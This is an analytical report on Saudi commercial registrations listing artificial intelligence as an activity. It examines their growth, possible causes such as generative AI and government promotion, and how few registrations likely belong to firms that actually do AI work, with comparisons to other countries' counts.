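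The claim fits the 2025 figures better. Arab News' *Saudi Vision 2030 sectors fuel company growth*, published in January, shows AI growing fastest among the priority activities it lists, at 34%, followed by tour organising at 31%, virtual and augmented reality at 29% and vehicle charging stations at 26%. In October 2026, Akhbaar24 still put AI first among the promising activities, although the same sentence gave a higher rate for cloud computing.

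AI's growth has also been steadier than that of several other activities. AI registrations grew by 34% in the year to June 2025 and by 31% in the year to September 2026. Arab News' *Saudi business sector surpasses 1.7m registrations* (2025) gives growth rates for the year to September 2025. Since then, growth has slowed from 91% to 52% in lodging, from 49% to 35% in logistics and from 43% to 15% in exhibitions, while e-commerce growth has risen from 5% to 25%.

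The slowdown in exhibitions may be smaller than it looks. Arab News reported 26,372 registrations for September 2025, and a rise from there to about 32,500 would be 23%. The ministry may have revised the earlier count or changed what the category covers.

### Which activities the ministry announces

The Saudi Ministry of Commerce publishes figures for only a small part of the official list of activities. Its quarterly bulletin gives totals for the register and highlights selected activities. The contents page of the *Business Sector Bulletin, Third Quarter 2023* (2023) lists these as the "most prominent" activities in promising sectors.

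The choice changes from quarter to quarter:

- For the second quarter of 2025, according to Zawya, the ministry highlighted AI, blockchain, big data, insurance and amusement parks, among others.
- For the third quarter, its own notice named game development, augmented reality, logistics and e-commerce, but not AI.
- For the fourth quarter, AI was back, along with cybersecurity, vehicle charging and healthcare, as Saudi Gazette (2026) reported.
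- In the first quarter of 2026, the ministry singled out AI in connection with the Year of Artificial Intelligence, according to Okaz.

In its themed releases of autumn 2026, the ministry gave each activity's current count, the count a year earlier and the growth rate.

The ministry also announces slow growth. It reported the 5% rise in e-commerce in October 2025, and a 9% rise for the whole of that year. Commercial agencies represent other companies and brands in Saudi Arabia, and their entries are separate from commercial registrations. On 29 November 2026, the ministry reported that these entries had risen by 4% to 9,344, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Commercial agencies in Saudi Arabia rise 4% to 9.3 thousand* (2026). The article still presents the 4% rise as a sign of growing confidence in the market.

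None of the activities in these announcements shrank, but some others almost certainly did, since the list has thousands of activities and tens of thousands of registrations end each quarter. The ministry seems to choose activities mainly for their importance to government policy, which would explain why e-commerce appears in both slow and fast years. But the government also spends money and changes rules to support its priorities, so choosing by priority tends to favor fast-growing activities.

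Dropping an activity from the announcements can also hide a slowdown. Virtual and augmented reality grew by 59% in the year to September 2025 and app development by 45%, but neither was among the four technology activities in the release of 24 November 2026. Without their new counts, readers cannot tell whether AI grew faster than the two activities closest to it on the list.

### Why so many activities outgrow the register

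There are two ways for many activities to grow by about 30% while the register grows by 8%. Growth may be concentrated in the activities the ministry announces, while others grow slowly or shrink. Or the average registration may list more activities than it did a year ago.

Suppose a register has 100 registrations that list three activities each, so the activity counts add up to 300. A year later it has 108 registrations. If each still lists three activities, the counts add up to 324, also a rise of 8%, so if any activity grew by 30%, others must have grown by less than 8%. For every activity to grow by 30%, the counts would have to add up to 390, or about 3.6 activities per registration.

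The transport figures support the first explanation. Road freight accounts for 81% of the sector's increase, and the rest of the sector grew by 12%. A sector can therefore grow by 31% because of one very fast-growing activity. The ministry can easily find such activities in a list of thousands.

The classification has only 21 sectors, so there is less room to choose among them. The three with published counts (manufacturing, transport and storage, and mining) gained a combined 85,433 registrations. That is a 23% rise, almost three times as fast as the register's growth.

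New businesses that each belong to one sector could hardly have produced that increase. According to Gad's figures, construction received 66,007 of the 123,000 registrations issued in the last quarter of 2025, and wholesale and retail received 24,997, leaving 26% for all other sectors. If that share stayed the same and the ministry issued another 71,000 registrations in the third quarter of 2026, those other sectors would have received about 87,000 new registrations over the year. Manufacturing, transport and mining gained 85,433, which would leave fewer than 2,000 for hotels, restaurants, clinics, farms and software firms even if no business closed, yet lodges alone gained more than 6,000.

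Many registrations must therefore count towards more than one sector, or many existing businesses must have added activities in these sectors. But multiple counting alone does not explain the fast growth, because the activity counts together would have grown by only 8% if registrations had listed as many activities on average in 2026 as in 2025.

The average number of activities per business may well have risen, because limited liability companies now make up a larger share of the register. Their number grew from 502,000 in September 2025 to more than 612,000 in June 2026, accounting for about 110,000 of the register's net increase of roughly 130,000. The number of one-owner establishments rose by only 1% or 2%. If companies typically register more activities than these establishments do, the average rises as their share grows, even if no existing business changes its entry.

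The 2025 law's branch rules could have a similar effect, because merging a branch into the main registration removes an entry but keeps its activities. Some of the gap between AI's growth rate and the register's would then come from slower growth in total entries rather than greater interest in AI.

From September 2025 to June 2026, AI registrations grew by 20%, slightly less than the 22% growth in limited liability companies. The ministry has not said whether most AI registrations belong to companies, but if they do, AI grew no faster than companies in general over that period.

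That comparison depends heavily on the last quarter of 2025, when the number of limited liability companies jumped by about 69,000. The ministry issued an average of only about 48,000 company registrations a quarter that year, so conversions of existing businesses or a change in counting may have contributed to the jump. In the first half of 2026, AI registrations grew by 15%, clearly faster than limited liability companies (7%) and the whole register (about 3%).

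The ministry could separate the two explanations by adding up the counts for every activity in each September and dividing each total by the number of registrations at the time. If the average number of activities per registration was unchanged, the fast growth was concentrated in certain activities. If it rose by about a fifth, longer lists of activities could account for most of the difference between 30% and 8%. Counts of active registrations in construction and in wholesale and retail would also help, because these two sectors receive most new registrations. If those counts also grew much faster than 8%, slow-growing activities would be unlikely to offset them.

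The ministry would need to publish how many of the 24,693 registrations list AI as their main activity, and how many already existed in September 2025 without listing AI. A split between companies and establishments would show whether AI registrations among companies are growing faster than company registrations overall or at the same rate.

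## Why are more businesses registering for AI?

The spread of generative AI best fits the timing of the increase. AI registrations grew by 26% in 2022 and by 43% in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Year of Artificial Intelligence began in 2026, when growth was already slowing. Foreign investors probably account for only a small part of the increase. Much of the latest rise may not be specific to AI, because many other activities on the register also grew quickly.

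The Ministry of Commerce's counts do not show why owners chose an activity, and newspapers have offered their own explanations. Al-Eqtisadiah credited growing investment in the digital economy and faster adoption of new technology, but its only evidence was the counts, and it gave the same explanation for video games and cybersecurity. In September, Arab News said that computer programming and communication had largely driven the growth. This describes how the businesses are classified more than why they registered, because the official list puts AI technologies under computer programming.

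### The Year of Artificial Intelligence

In April 2026, Saudi Gazette reported that the cabinet had recently approved naming 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, which it described as a way to build national momentum around the technology. The campaign could raise registrations without any new money. Owners who keep hearing that the government wants AI may expect customers or contracts to follow, and they can add the activity to an existing registration with little more than an online update.

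If the designation had a large effect, registrations in 2026 should look different from those in 2025. The table compares the first nine months of each year, using the ministry's year-end and September counts.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI registrations at the start of the year | 14,585 | 19,638 |
| Net increase from January to September | 4,261 | 5,055 |
| Growth over the nine months | 29% | 26% |

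The net increase in AI registrations was 19% larger in 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Before any designation, the increase for all of 2025 was already about 20% larger than the increase for 2024, so registrations continued along roughly the same path. The ministry's lower set of year-end counts leads to the same conclusion, with growth of 33% in 2025 and 30% in 2026.

This comparison cannot rule out an effect from the campaign. Without it, growth might have slowed more sharply in 2026, especially as the whole register was growing more slowly. AI's share of the register also seems to have risen only in 2026, as we would expect if the campaign worked, but this depends on the uncertain count for December 2025.

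The designation clearly did not start the rise, since growth was fastest in 2023 and 2024.

### SDAIA and public contracts

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government body in charge of AI policy, was founded in 2019, two years before the ministry's AI counts begin. Its existence alone therefore cannot explain why growth jumped in 2023. Individual programmes could still have had an effect, by helping founders directly or by training people who later start firms.

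Grants and accelerators, which give start-ups a few months of funding and advice, are probably too small to explain much of the total. An accelerator that admitted 100 firms a year would account for less than 2% of the latest annual increase of 5,847, even if all of them were new to the register. Training can reach far more people, but most of them will look for jobs instead of starting businesses.

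Venture capital is also too small to explain the rise. Okaz's *9,018 new investment licences in Saudi Arabia in 90 days* (2026) reports 72 venture capital deals in the country in the first half of 2026, the largest worth 97.5 million riyals (about $26 million). AI registrations rose by about 2,950 in the same six months. Even if all 72 deals had gone to newly registered AI firms, they would have covered only about one in 40 of the added registrations.

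Public contracts could have a wider effect, because many firms prepare to bid for each contract, though only one wins it. Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot and accepts bids only from businesses registered for AI. Ten software companies might add AI to their registrations to compete, and the nine that lose would keep it, so a single project would raise the AI count by ten.

This incentive is stronger when public buyers check closely that a bidder's registered activities match the work. If a buyer accepts any programming company, such a company doesn't need to add AI to its registration. But even without a formal requirement, a cautious owner might add AI so that no buyer could reject the bid for lacking it.

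### Demand for AI

AI use in Saudi Arabia has grown much faster than AI business registrations. According to Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026), 45.2% of internet users used AI tools in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The figure comes from the annual Saudi Internet Report by CST, the technology regulator.

| Age group | Internet users who used AI tools in 2025 |
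|---|---|
| 10–19 | 53.4% |
| 20–29 | 55.7% |
| 60–74 | 14.8% |
| All ages | 45.2% |

More users could lead to more registrations in two ways. Businesses may hire local firms to install AI systems or adapt them to Arabic, which leads founders to register companies that do this work. People who use AI may also see something they could sell. The second explanation fits the age pattern, since people in their twenties use AI most and are old enough to start a business.

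The survey is only indirect evidence for either route. Someone who uses a foreign chatbot for homework or recipes is an AI user but buys nothing from a Saudi firm. Most of the 10–19 group are too young to be business customers. A survey of how many companies pay for AI services, and whether their suppliers are Saudi, would better measure the demand that newly registered firms could meet.

Demand for AI may well have helped to keep registrations growing, but the timing only loosely supports this. The share of internet users who use AI more than doubled in 2025, while the number of AI registrations added that year was about 20% higher than in 2024. Founders may take a year or so to respond, but the number added in the first nine months of 2026 was again only 19% higher than in the same period of 2025.

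### Foreign investors

Foreign investors need an investment licence before they can register a business. The Ministry of Investment issued 9,851 of these licences in the third quarter of 2026, 111% more than the 4,667 issued a year earlier, according to Arab News' *Saudi investment licences more than double in Q3 as construction leads* (2026). Each new foreign-owned business could list AI as its main activity or as one of many.

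| Sector | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | about 1,620 | 3,029 | 87% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | about 920 | 2,290 | 149% |
| Manufacturing | about 590 | 1,084 | 85% |
| All other sectors, including technology | about 1,540 | 3,448 | about 124% |
| **All licences** | **4,667** | **9,851** | **111%** |

The 2025 sector figures are calculated from the 2026 counts and growth rates. The three largest sectors received about 65% of the licences, as Okaz's *Investment licences in Saudi Arabia rise 111% in 90 days* (2026) also reports. Technology firms shared the remaining 35% with all other businesses, including hotels, clinics and transport companies.

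DataSaudi, a government statistics site, lists 191 foreign licences in information and communication for the last quarter of 2023. At that rate, there would be about 760 licences a year, equal to 13% of the latest annual increase in AI registrations. If the number had quadrupled since then, the licences could account for about half of the increase, but only if every licence holder registered for AI. Many would not, because the sector also includes publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies.

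The changes over time suggest that foreign investors contributed much less. Licences more than doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, but the net increase in AI registrations rose only from about 1,900 to about 2,100. If foreign investors had accounted for half of the 1,900 and their AI registrations had grown in line with licences, the 2026 figure would have been about 2,950. The actual figure fits a foreign share of about a tenth in 2025. This estimate assumes that AI registrations from other sources stayed the same and that foreign investors were equally likely to list AI in both years.

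Other periods show a similar mismatch. Sharikat Mubasher reported that investment licences rose by 69% in 2025, to around 24,000, and by 85% in the fourth quarter. But AI registrations grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, and their net increase fell by more than half between the third and fourth quarters. Some investors may have registered months after they received a licence, which would make the quarterly comparison less reliable but affect the annual one less.

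The 111% figure may also exaggerate the growth in foreign entry. The second and third quarters of 2025 had 2,561 and 4,667 licences. For the year's total to reach 24,000, the other two quarters must have averaged about 8,400 each, not far below 2026 levels. Either the middle of 2025 was unusually weak, or the Ministry of Investment has since changed how it counts that year's licences. If it changed the method for only some quarters, the comparison between licences and AI registrations is also less reliable.

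Foreign investors do seem to own a larger share of new businesses overall than they did a year ago. In the second quarter of 2025, licences equalled about 3% of commercial registrations issued. A year later, Okaz reported 9,018 licences, equal to about 13% of that quarter's registrations. Not every licence leads to a registration in the same quarter, but the increase is large enough to suggest that the foreign-owned share has grown.

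Two policies may have encouraged businesses to register. Since January 2024, Saudi government agencies have generally not given contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are in another Middle Eastern country. A new Investment Law, intended to treat foreign and Saudi investors more equally, took effect in February 2025. Neither policy is specific to AI, and growth in AI registrations slowed in both years. The headquarters rule mainly affects multinational companies. There are too few of them to add thousands of registrations directly, but their local suppliers may also register.

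### Young owners, women and Riyadh

The Saudi Ministry of Commerce has linked the growth in AI to young people. In July 2025, for World Youth Skills Day, it announced that owners aged 18 to 40 had more than 474,000 active establishment registrations. It said this was 38% of all active registrations, but the numbers fit only if the 38% refers to establishments, because they imply a total of about 1.25 million. That is close to the number of establishments but far below the whole register.

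The same announcement lists four activities in which it says young people drove growth:

| Registered activity | Active registrations, end of June 2025 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| App development | 18,780 | 28% |
| Artificial intelligence technologies | 14,409 | 34% |
| Electronic game development | 8,260 | 32% |
| Film, video and television production | 5,752 | 20% |

It is unclear from the wording whether these counts cover only young owners or all owners. The ministry's later figures imply roughly 17,000 AI registrations on that date. If all 14,409 AI registrations belonged to people aged 18 to 40, this group would have held about 85% of that total, more than double its share of establishments. This would also explain why 14,409 is lower than the later figures imply.

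There are reasons to doubt this reading. The Saudi financial news site Argaam gave the same figure, 14,409, for AI in general. The counts for mid-2023 and mid-2024, which the press reported as national figures with no age limit, do not fit the later series either. Companies can have several owners of different ages, so it is unclear how the ministry would have assigned them to an age group. The announcement may have used national counts to illustrate a point about young people.

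Young owners are probably overrepresented in AI, since young people use it most, but that alone would not explain the growth in registrations. To attribute the growth to them, the ministry would have to show that their registrations grew faster than those of older owners, and the announcement has no figures for older owners.

The figures on women also cover all activities, not just AI. According to the headline of an article that Al-Eqtisadiah links to, women accounted for 48% of registrations when the register held 1.86 million. Companies with several owners are hard to classify by sex, so this share probably refers to establishments or to newly issued registrations. Women's share of AI registrations could be well above or below 48%.

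The main cause of the rise was probably nationwide. Counts published in mid-2024 and mid-2025 show similar growth in AI registrations in Riyadh, Makkah and the Eastern Province. If contracts from ministries in the capital, Riyadh, were the main cause, AI registrations should have grown much faster there than elsewhere. Riyadh did have more AI registrations than any other region in mid-2026, according to Akhbaar24, but it would probably lead in most business activities, since it received about 39% of all registrations issued in the third quarter of 2025.

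### Cheaper software firms

Generative AI may have raised registrations by making software businesses cheaper to start. A founder who once needed two programmers and a designer can now build a first product with a monthly subscription to an AI coding tool. Consultants can use AI to prepare reports or translations they would previously have paid someone else to produce. More people can therefore afford to start a business, including those who keep their jobs and work on it in the evening.

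ChatGPT's release also gave small firms something new to sell. Before then, an AI business usually needed people who could collect data and train a model. Afterwards, a programmer could pay to use another company's model and build a customer-service assistant around it. A web design agency could offer the same service and add AI to its registration without hiring anyone.

The dates support this explanation better than the others. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The yearly increase in AI registrations doubled in 2023 and has been larger every year since. SDAIA was already several years old, and the headquarters rule, the Investment Law and the Year of Artificial Intelligence all came later.

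Still, the evidence is one jump in a series of year-end counts. The ministry could test whether cheaper programming was the main cause by publishing the same series for neighbouring activities. If it was, registrations for app development and other software activities should also have grown faster in 2023. If only AI registrations sped up, founders were more likely responding to the new market, or choosing the AI label for work they would once have registered under another code.

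Later figures for other activities are mixed. App development grew by 28% in the year to June 2025, which fits a fall in the cost of software. But e-commerce, where AI can also write product descriptions and build websites, grew by only 5% in the year to September 2025, then by 25% in the following year. AI coding tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, yet the percentage growth in AI registrations fell throughout that period. Cheaper software therefore explains the start of the fast growth better than what happened later.

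### How much could be specific to AI?

None of these explanations accounts for road freight and tourist lodges, where registrations grew even faster than in AI. Some of the rise in AI registrations probably had causes that affected much of the register, such as a growing economy, easier registration or a tendency to list more activities on each entry. Al-Eqtisadiah cites official figures of 4.9% growth in the non-oil economy in 2025. Growth at that rate would encourage people to start many kinds of business, but it is far too slow to explain a 31% rise directly.

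Growth in other sectors gives a rough estimate of how much of the increase was not specific to AI. Registrations in manufacturing, transport and mining together grew by 23% over the year to September 2026. If AI registrations had grown at the same rate, they would have increased by about 4,400. The remaining 1,500 or so, about a quarter of the actual increase, would be specific to AI.

That estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The ministry chose to publish figures for those three sectors, and they may have grown faster than most. If the whole register's growth rate of about 8% is a better guide to the common part of the rise, that part accounts for about 1,500 AI registrations, leaving more than 4,300 for causes specific to AI. Those causes could therefore account for anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the rise.

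Generative AI is the most likely main cause of that part, because AI registrations sped up soon after ChatGPT appeared and have risen by more each year since. Growing use of AI probably helped sustain the rise. Government promotion may have added to it, particularly if firms expected public contracts, but the 2026 designation had no clear effect on the counts. Foreign entry is the weakest explanation, since AI registrations barely responded when investment licences doubled.

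These causes also affect one another, so even better data would not fully separate their contributions. If a Jordanian programmer opened a Riyadh office to sell an Arabic chatbot to a ministry, that one registration would reflect foreign investment, the generative AI boom and government demand.

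## How many of the registered businesses do AI work?

Probably only a small minority of the 24,693 AI registrations belong to businesses whose main work is AI. The Ministry of Commerce has not published how many do, but narrower counts of Saudi AI firms range from a few dozen to several hundred. Those counts miss many small consultancies and software firms that do some AI work for clients, so the number of businesses earning money from AI could be a few thousand.

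In its survey of the register on 4 November 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah called registrations an early indicator. More registrations need not mean an equal rise in revenue or value added (the value of what businesses produce minus the cost of what they buy to produce it). The newspaper argued that the economic value depends on how many registered businesses go on to operate, sell and hire, and that the results would appear later in figures for investment, output and employment.

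Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the ministry carried out more than 144,000 inspections in the third quarter of 2026. Inspectors were checking whether shops and online stores followed the rules, as part of consumer protection. These visits would not establish whether a firm registered for AI had ever sold any AI products or services.

Other outlets have treated registrations as companies. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi AI Sector Surges With 240% Growth In Company Registrations* described the 19,638 registrations at the end of 2025 as more than 19,600 "AI companies". Many of these registrations probably belong to one-owner establishments or list AI only as a minor activity.

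### Counts of AI companies

Saudi Arabia has 664 companies working in data and AI, according to accounts of the Year of Artificial Intelligence. The accounts don't define this category, and "data" could include firms that analyse sales figures without using AI. Still, 664 is the closest available figure for what most readers would call "AI companies". That is one company for every 37 AI registrations, or one for every 30 using the registration count from the end of 2025, which is closer in date to the 664 figure.

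Legal form explains at most part of that gap. Suppose the count of 664 excludes every one-owner establishment, and companies hold a third of AI registrations, as they do of the whole register. Companies would then hold about 8,200 AI registrations, still about 12 for each company in the narrower count. The rest must come from companies that the compilers overlooked, companies that do too little AI work to qualify, and companies that do no AI work.

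SDAIA also certifies AI firms. Saudi Gazette reported in December 2025 that national AI companies had received more than 50 accreditation certificates for developing AI-based products. A certificate is much better evidence of AI work than a registration, since the company must have a product. But companies have little reason to apply for a certificate if their customers don't ask for one, and a company with several products might hold several certificates. The number of certificates is therefore a poor guide to the number of AI firms.

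Few organisations build AI models themselves. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the launch of four large language models developed in the country, along with 17 AI applications. Even if each had a different developer, that would be 21 organisations. Most businesses that do AI work in Saudi Arabia presumably adapt or resell models that someone else trained. This is also AI work, but it is harder to count.

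The official number of small and medium-sized firms does not help to check the register. Zawya reports more than 1.7 million such firms in 2025, up from 429,000 in 2016. The commercial register had about 1.86 million entries at the end of 2025. The totals are so close that officials may have counted small firms largely from registrations. If so, a breakdown by activity would probably include the same unused entries as the ministry's AI count.

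### Start-up funding

Investors normally examine a business before funding it, so a venture deal is fairly good evidence that the business is building something. MAGNiTT, which tracks start-up investment in the Middle East, counts two kinds of AI start-up. "AI-native" firms are built around AI, while "AI-enabled" firms use it to improve another product. An online shop with an AI recommendation system could count as AI-enabled.

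Saudi AI start-ups raised $235 million in 2025, according to EnterpriseAM's summary of MAGNiTT's figures. That was 248% more than in 2024, which implies about $68 million that year. AI-native firms received $170 million of the 2025 total. AI start-ups in the United Arab Emirates, which has a much smaller population, raised $519 million.

MAGNiTT's deal counts show that few of the registered businesses raised venture capital in 2025. AI in Arabia's *The New Gulf Gold Rush* (2026) reports 194 AI deals across the Middle East and North Africa that year, and EnterpriseAM puts 15 of them in Egypt. That leaves 179 for Saudi Arabia and the rest of the region. If Saudi Arabia's share of deals matched its 27% share of the funding, it had about 52. The number of funded firms may be lower still, since one start-up can close two deals in a year. Even if all 179 deals went to different Saudi businesses,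 those businesses would account for fewer than 1% of AI registrations.

Start-ups in all sectors closed 257 deals in Saudi Arabia in 2025, worth $1.72 billion, according to Startup Scene's *Saudi Arabia Leads Middle East Venture Funding With $1.72B in 2025* (2026). About 14% of the money went to AI, compared with 22% across the region. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology reports 244 deals for the same year.

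Venture funding and AI registrations have not moved together. In 2025, AI funding more than tripled while growth in AI registrations slowed to 35%. Okaz reported 72 deals in the first half of 2026, far below the 2025 average of about 128 per half-year, though its figures may not come from MAGNiTT. AI registrations grew by 15% in those six months.

Investors who specialise in AI also expect to back only a few firms. Red Sea Global, a state-owned property developer, and Bunat Ventures, a venture capital firm, set up a fund for AI start-ups in January 2026. They plan to support about 25 start-ups over three years, according to *Saudi Arabia Launches AI-venture Fund to Nurture Homegrown Startups* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

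Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Emerges as AI Powerhouse under Vision 2030* gives a much larger funding figure, $9.1 billion for AI companies. Other accounts of the Year of Artificial Intelligence say this came from 70 deals in 2025, an average of $130 million each. The total is 39 times MAGNiTT's figure for Saudi AI start-ups and more than five times all venture capital raised in the country that year, so most of it must be something else, such as finance for data centres or for state-backed AI companies. With 70 deals, the money reached at most about 70 businesses.

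| What was counted | Date | Number | As a share of 24,693 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI registrations | September 2026 | 24,693 | 100% |
| Companies working in data and AI (no definition given) | around the start of 2026 | 664 | 2.7% |
| AI venture deals in Saudi Arabia | 2025 | at most 179, perhaps about 50 | 0.7% or less |
| SDAIA certificates for AI companies | December 2025 | more than 50 | about 0.2% |

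Some of the 97% of AI registrations that appear empty may belong to businesses that do AI work. A two-person firm that installs chatbots for dental clinics can earn fees from its first month without venture capital or a certificate, and the compilers of the list of 664 may never have heard of it. Firms like this could easily outnumber the better-known ones by several to one.

### Jobs

Employment figures show that most AI registrations cannot belong to sizable AI firms. Saudi Arabia had 411,000 jobs in information and communications technology in 2025, up from 380,000 a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The total covers everyone from network engineers to software developers and does not count AI jobs separately.

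If each of the 19,638 AI registrations at the end of 2025 belonged to an AI firm with ten staff, those firms would have employed about 196,000 people, almost half of all ICT workers in the country. If each registration added during 2025 belonged to a firm with about six staff, those firms would account for all 31,000 ICT jobs added that year, leaving none for telephone companies, data centres or ordinary software firms.

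Two other possibilities fit the employment figures. Many AI registrations may belong to very small businesses, including people who work alone or in the evenings. Others may belong to contractors and trading companies, whose staff would appear under other industries.

Young technology firms in Saudi Arabia seem to be very small. According to the same annual report, more than 800 start-ups and early-stage ventures received support in 2025 and created more than 680 jobs, less than one new job per firm. The job count presumably excludes founders and existing staff.

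Figures on AI specialists are even less direct evidence. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (2026) cites a World Bank report that places Saudi Arabia among the economies with the highest net inflows of AI professionals in 2025, relative to the size of the group measured. A net inflow is arrivals minus departures, so it does not give the number of AI jobs. Many of the arrivals may work for banks, universities or government bodies.

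Many more businesses use AI than sell it. About 33.1% of Saudi businesses used AI in 2025, according to figures from GASTAT, the statistics authority, reported in Arab News' *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* (2026). The share was highest in information and communications, at 61.1%, and was 52.9% in finance and insurance. About one in 95 entries on the commercial register listed AI at the end of 2025, so the great majority of businesses that used AI had not registered for it.

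### A check using factories

Manufacturing registrations can be compared with actual activity because factories are easy to observe. The register had 255,188 active manufacturing registrations at the end of September 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi manufacturing registrations rise 18% as industrial activity expands* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Mineral Resources, which licenses factories, has put the number of factories at a little over 12,000 in recent years, which works out to roughly 20 registrations per factory.

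The yearly increase is also too large for new factories to explain. Manufacturing registrations rose by 39,491 in twelve months, about three times the total number of factories in the country.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. The international classification behind the Saudi list puts bakeries, tailors, carpenters and printing shops under manufacturing, and few of these would count as factories. A trading company could also register a manufacturing activity it never carries out. GASTAT's establishment statistics would be a closer comparison than the factory count because they use the same classification and cover small workshops. However, they assign each business to its main activity. Any remaining gap would reflect secondary activities and businesses that had stopped trading.

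The same ministry counts manufacturing and AI registrations under the same rules. If manufacturing registrations can exceed factories by 20 to one, a large number of AI registrations is not evidence of many AI laboratories or product companies, and a rise of thousands in a year is not evidence of thousands of new ones.

Dividing the AI count by 20, however, would not give a reliable estimate of the number of AI firms (about 1,200), because the ratio for manufacturing depends on how many bakeries and tailors there are, which has no bearing on AI. A factory also needs land, machines and an industrial licence, so many people who register for manufacturing may never open one. Someone with a laptop can start selling AI services the same day, so a larger share of AI registrations could be in use. But an activity that costs nothing to start is also easy to add to a registration and forget.

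### How many new businesses become employers?

The United States has better data on what happens after a founder files the paperwork. The US Census Bureau's Business Formation Statistics start from applications for an Employer Identification Number, the tax number a business needs before it can hire. The form asks about the planned business, including its legal form, industry and when it expects to pay its first wages. The bureau then matches applications with payroll records and counts how many applicants become employers within four and eight quarters.

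Americans filed about 3.5 million business applications in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023. In the years before the pandemic, roughly one in ten led to a business with a payroll within two years. Many of the others came from people who worked alone, needed a tax ID number to open a bank account, or never started a business.

*Early-Stage Business Formation* (Bayard, Dinlersoz, Dunne and colleagues, 2018) found that details on the application form help a good deal in predicting which applicants will become employers. Those that have set up a corporation or given a date for their first wages are much more likely to do so. The US Census Bureau publishes a separate series for these "high-propensity" applications, which make up about a third of the total. Economists forecasting hiring can use it to avoid most of the noise in the headline number.

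For *Starting Up AI* (2024), Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas searched US business applications from 2004 to 2023 for plans to develop AI or sell something that relied on it. The yearly number of these applications was flat until 2011, rose from 2012 and jumped in 2023. These applicants were more likely than others to become employers, and the resulting businesses had higher revenue and paid higher wages but were less likely to survive.

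The US jump in 2023 coincided with the peak in Saudi AI registration growth, which supports the view that generative AI prompted founders in both countries. In the United States, at least, businesses with the AI label were also more likely than average to hire someone. This counts against the idea that Saudi founders add "AI" to a form only because it is fashionable.

The one-in-ten rate itself does not carry over to Saudi Arabia, for several reasons:

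- The American rate is for new applications, while the Saudi total includes businesses that have already survived for years.
- An American applicant describes a planned business, while a Saudi AI registration may belong to an old construction company with hundreds of employees who do no AI work.
- The American test is a payroll. A freelance programmer with paying clients and no staff would fail it, although the programmer runs an operating business.
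- A US tax number is free and stays valid without any yearly step, whereas the yearly confirmation in Saudi Arabia should weed out some abandoned businesses.

The general pattern does carry over to Saudi Arabia, with many more people filing the first form than going on to employ anyone. In the American research, the share who become employers varies widely by type of applicant, so a single national conversion rate would be a poor guide to AI registrations even if Saudi Arabia published one.

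### How other countries count AI companies

The British government counts AI companies by what they sell. The UK's standard industrial classification has no code for AI, so researchers for the government's AI sector study search company websites and business databases for firms that offer AI products or services. They separate "dedicated" firms, whose main business is AI, from "diversified" firms, for which AI is one of several business lines. They then estimate how much revenue and how many jobs come from AI.

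The 2024 edition found more than 5,800 AI companies, with about £23.9 billion in AI revenue and about 86,000 employees. That is about 15 employees and £4 million in AI revenue per company, although a few very large firms raise both averages.

Saudi AI registrations cannot be businesses of that kind. At £4 million each, the 14,585 registered at the end of 2024 would have earned about £58 billion, or roughly 280 billion riyals. That is more than the entire Saudi ICT sector's operating revenue that year, which was 249.8 billion riyals according to Al-Eqtisadiah, and the newspaper notes that the sector covers far more than AI.

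The British method can miss a firm with a poor website and include one that exaggerates its use of AI. The previous edition counted about 3,700 companies, so the total rose by well over half in one year. Some of that growth may come from established software companies adding AI products, or from researchers getting better at finding AI companies.

The chamber of commerce in the emirate of Abu Dhabi counted 673 AI companies in 2025. That is almost the same as the 664 in the narrower Saudi count, although Saudi Arabia has about nine times as many people. By the Saudi registration count, Saudi Arabia has about 37 times as many AI businesses as Abu Dhabi. Either place could appear far ahead for its size, depending on which Saudi count is used.

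Two counts of AI businesses in China differ by a factor of roughly 370. Tianyancha, a data company that searches business registration records, found more than 1.67 million AI-related businesses in mid-2024, while Chinese officials put the number of AI companies at about 4,500 at around the same time. The "scope of business" on a Chinese registration, like the list of activities on a Saudi registration, can include work that the business might do one day.

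| Place | Date | Number | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | September 2026 | 24,693 | Registrations that list AI as an activity |
| Saudi Arabia | around the start of 2026 | 664 | Companies working in data and AI |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | over 5,800 | Companies that researchers found selling AI |
| Abu Dhabi | 2025 | 673 | AI companies, according to the chamber of commerce |
| China | mid-2024 | over 1.67 million | Businesses whose registration records relate to AI |
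| China | 2024 | about 4,500 | AI companies, according to officials |

A ranking of countries by these numbers would mostly reflect how the businesses were counted. Saudi Arabia would rank far above the United Kingdom on registrations and far below it on the narrower count. The British researchers count a firm only if they find evidence that it sells AI, which the Saudi registration count does not require. The Saudi and Chinese registration counts also differ, because the Saudi one covers a single official activity, while a search of Chinese records can pick up any business with related words in its entry.

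The Saudi count is also about two years more recent than the British and Chinese ones, which affects the comparison because Saudi AI registrations rose by well over half in that time.

None of these totals measures the size of the businesses. A company with 2,000 engineers adds one to the count, and so does a student with a registered trade name. A country could have fewer AI companies than its neighbour because its largest AI companies had bought the others.

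### What registrations are good for

Because nearly every business has to register, the ministry's figure includes small firms in provincial towns that narrower counts, such as those from venture capital databases, would miss. The ministry also has a separate code for AI, which British researchers lack.

Registrations are also quick and cheap to count, and the ministry released its September figures within two months. The British study needs a team of researchers and appears only once a year. Because it describes a year that has already ended, it can miss a generation of AI products.

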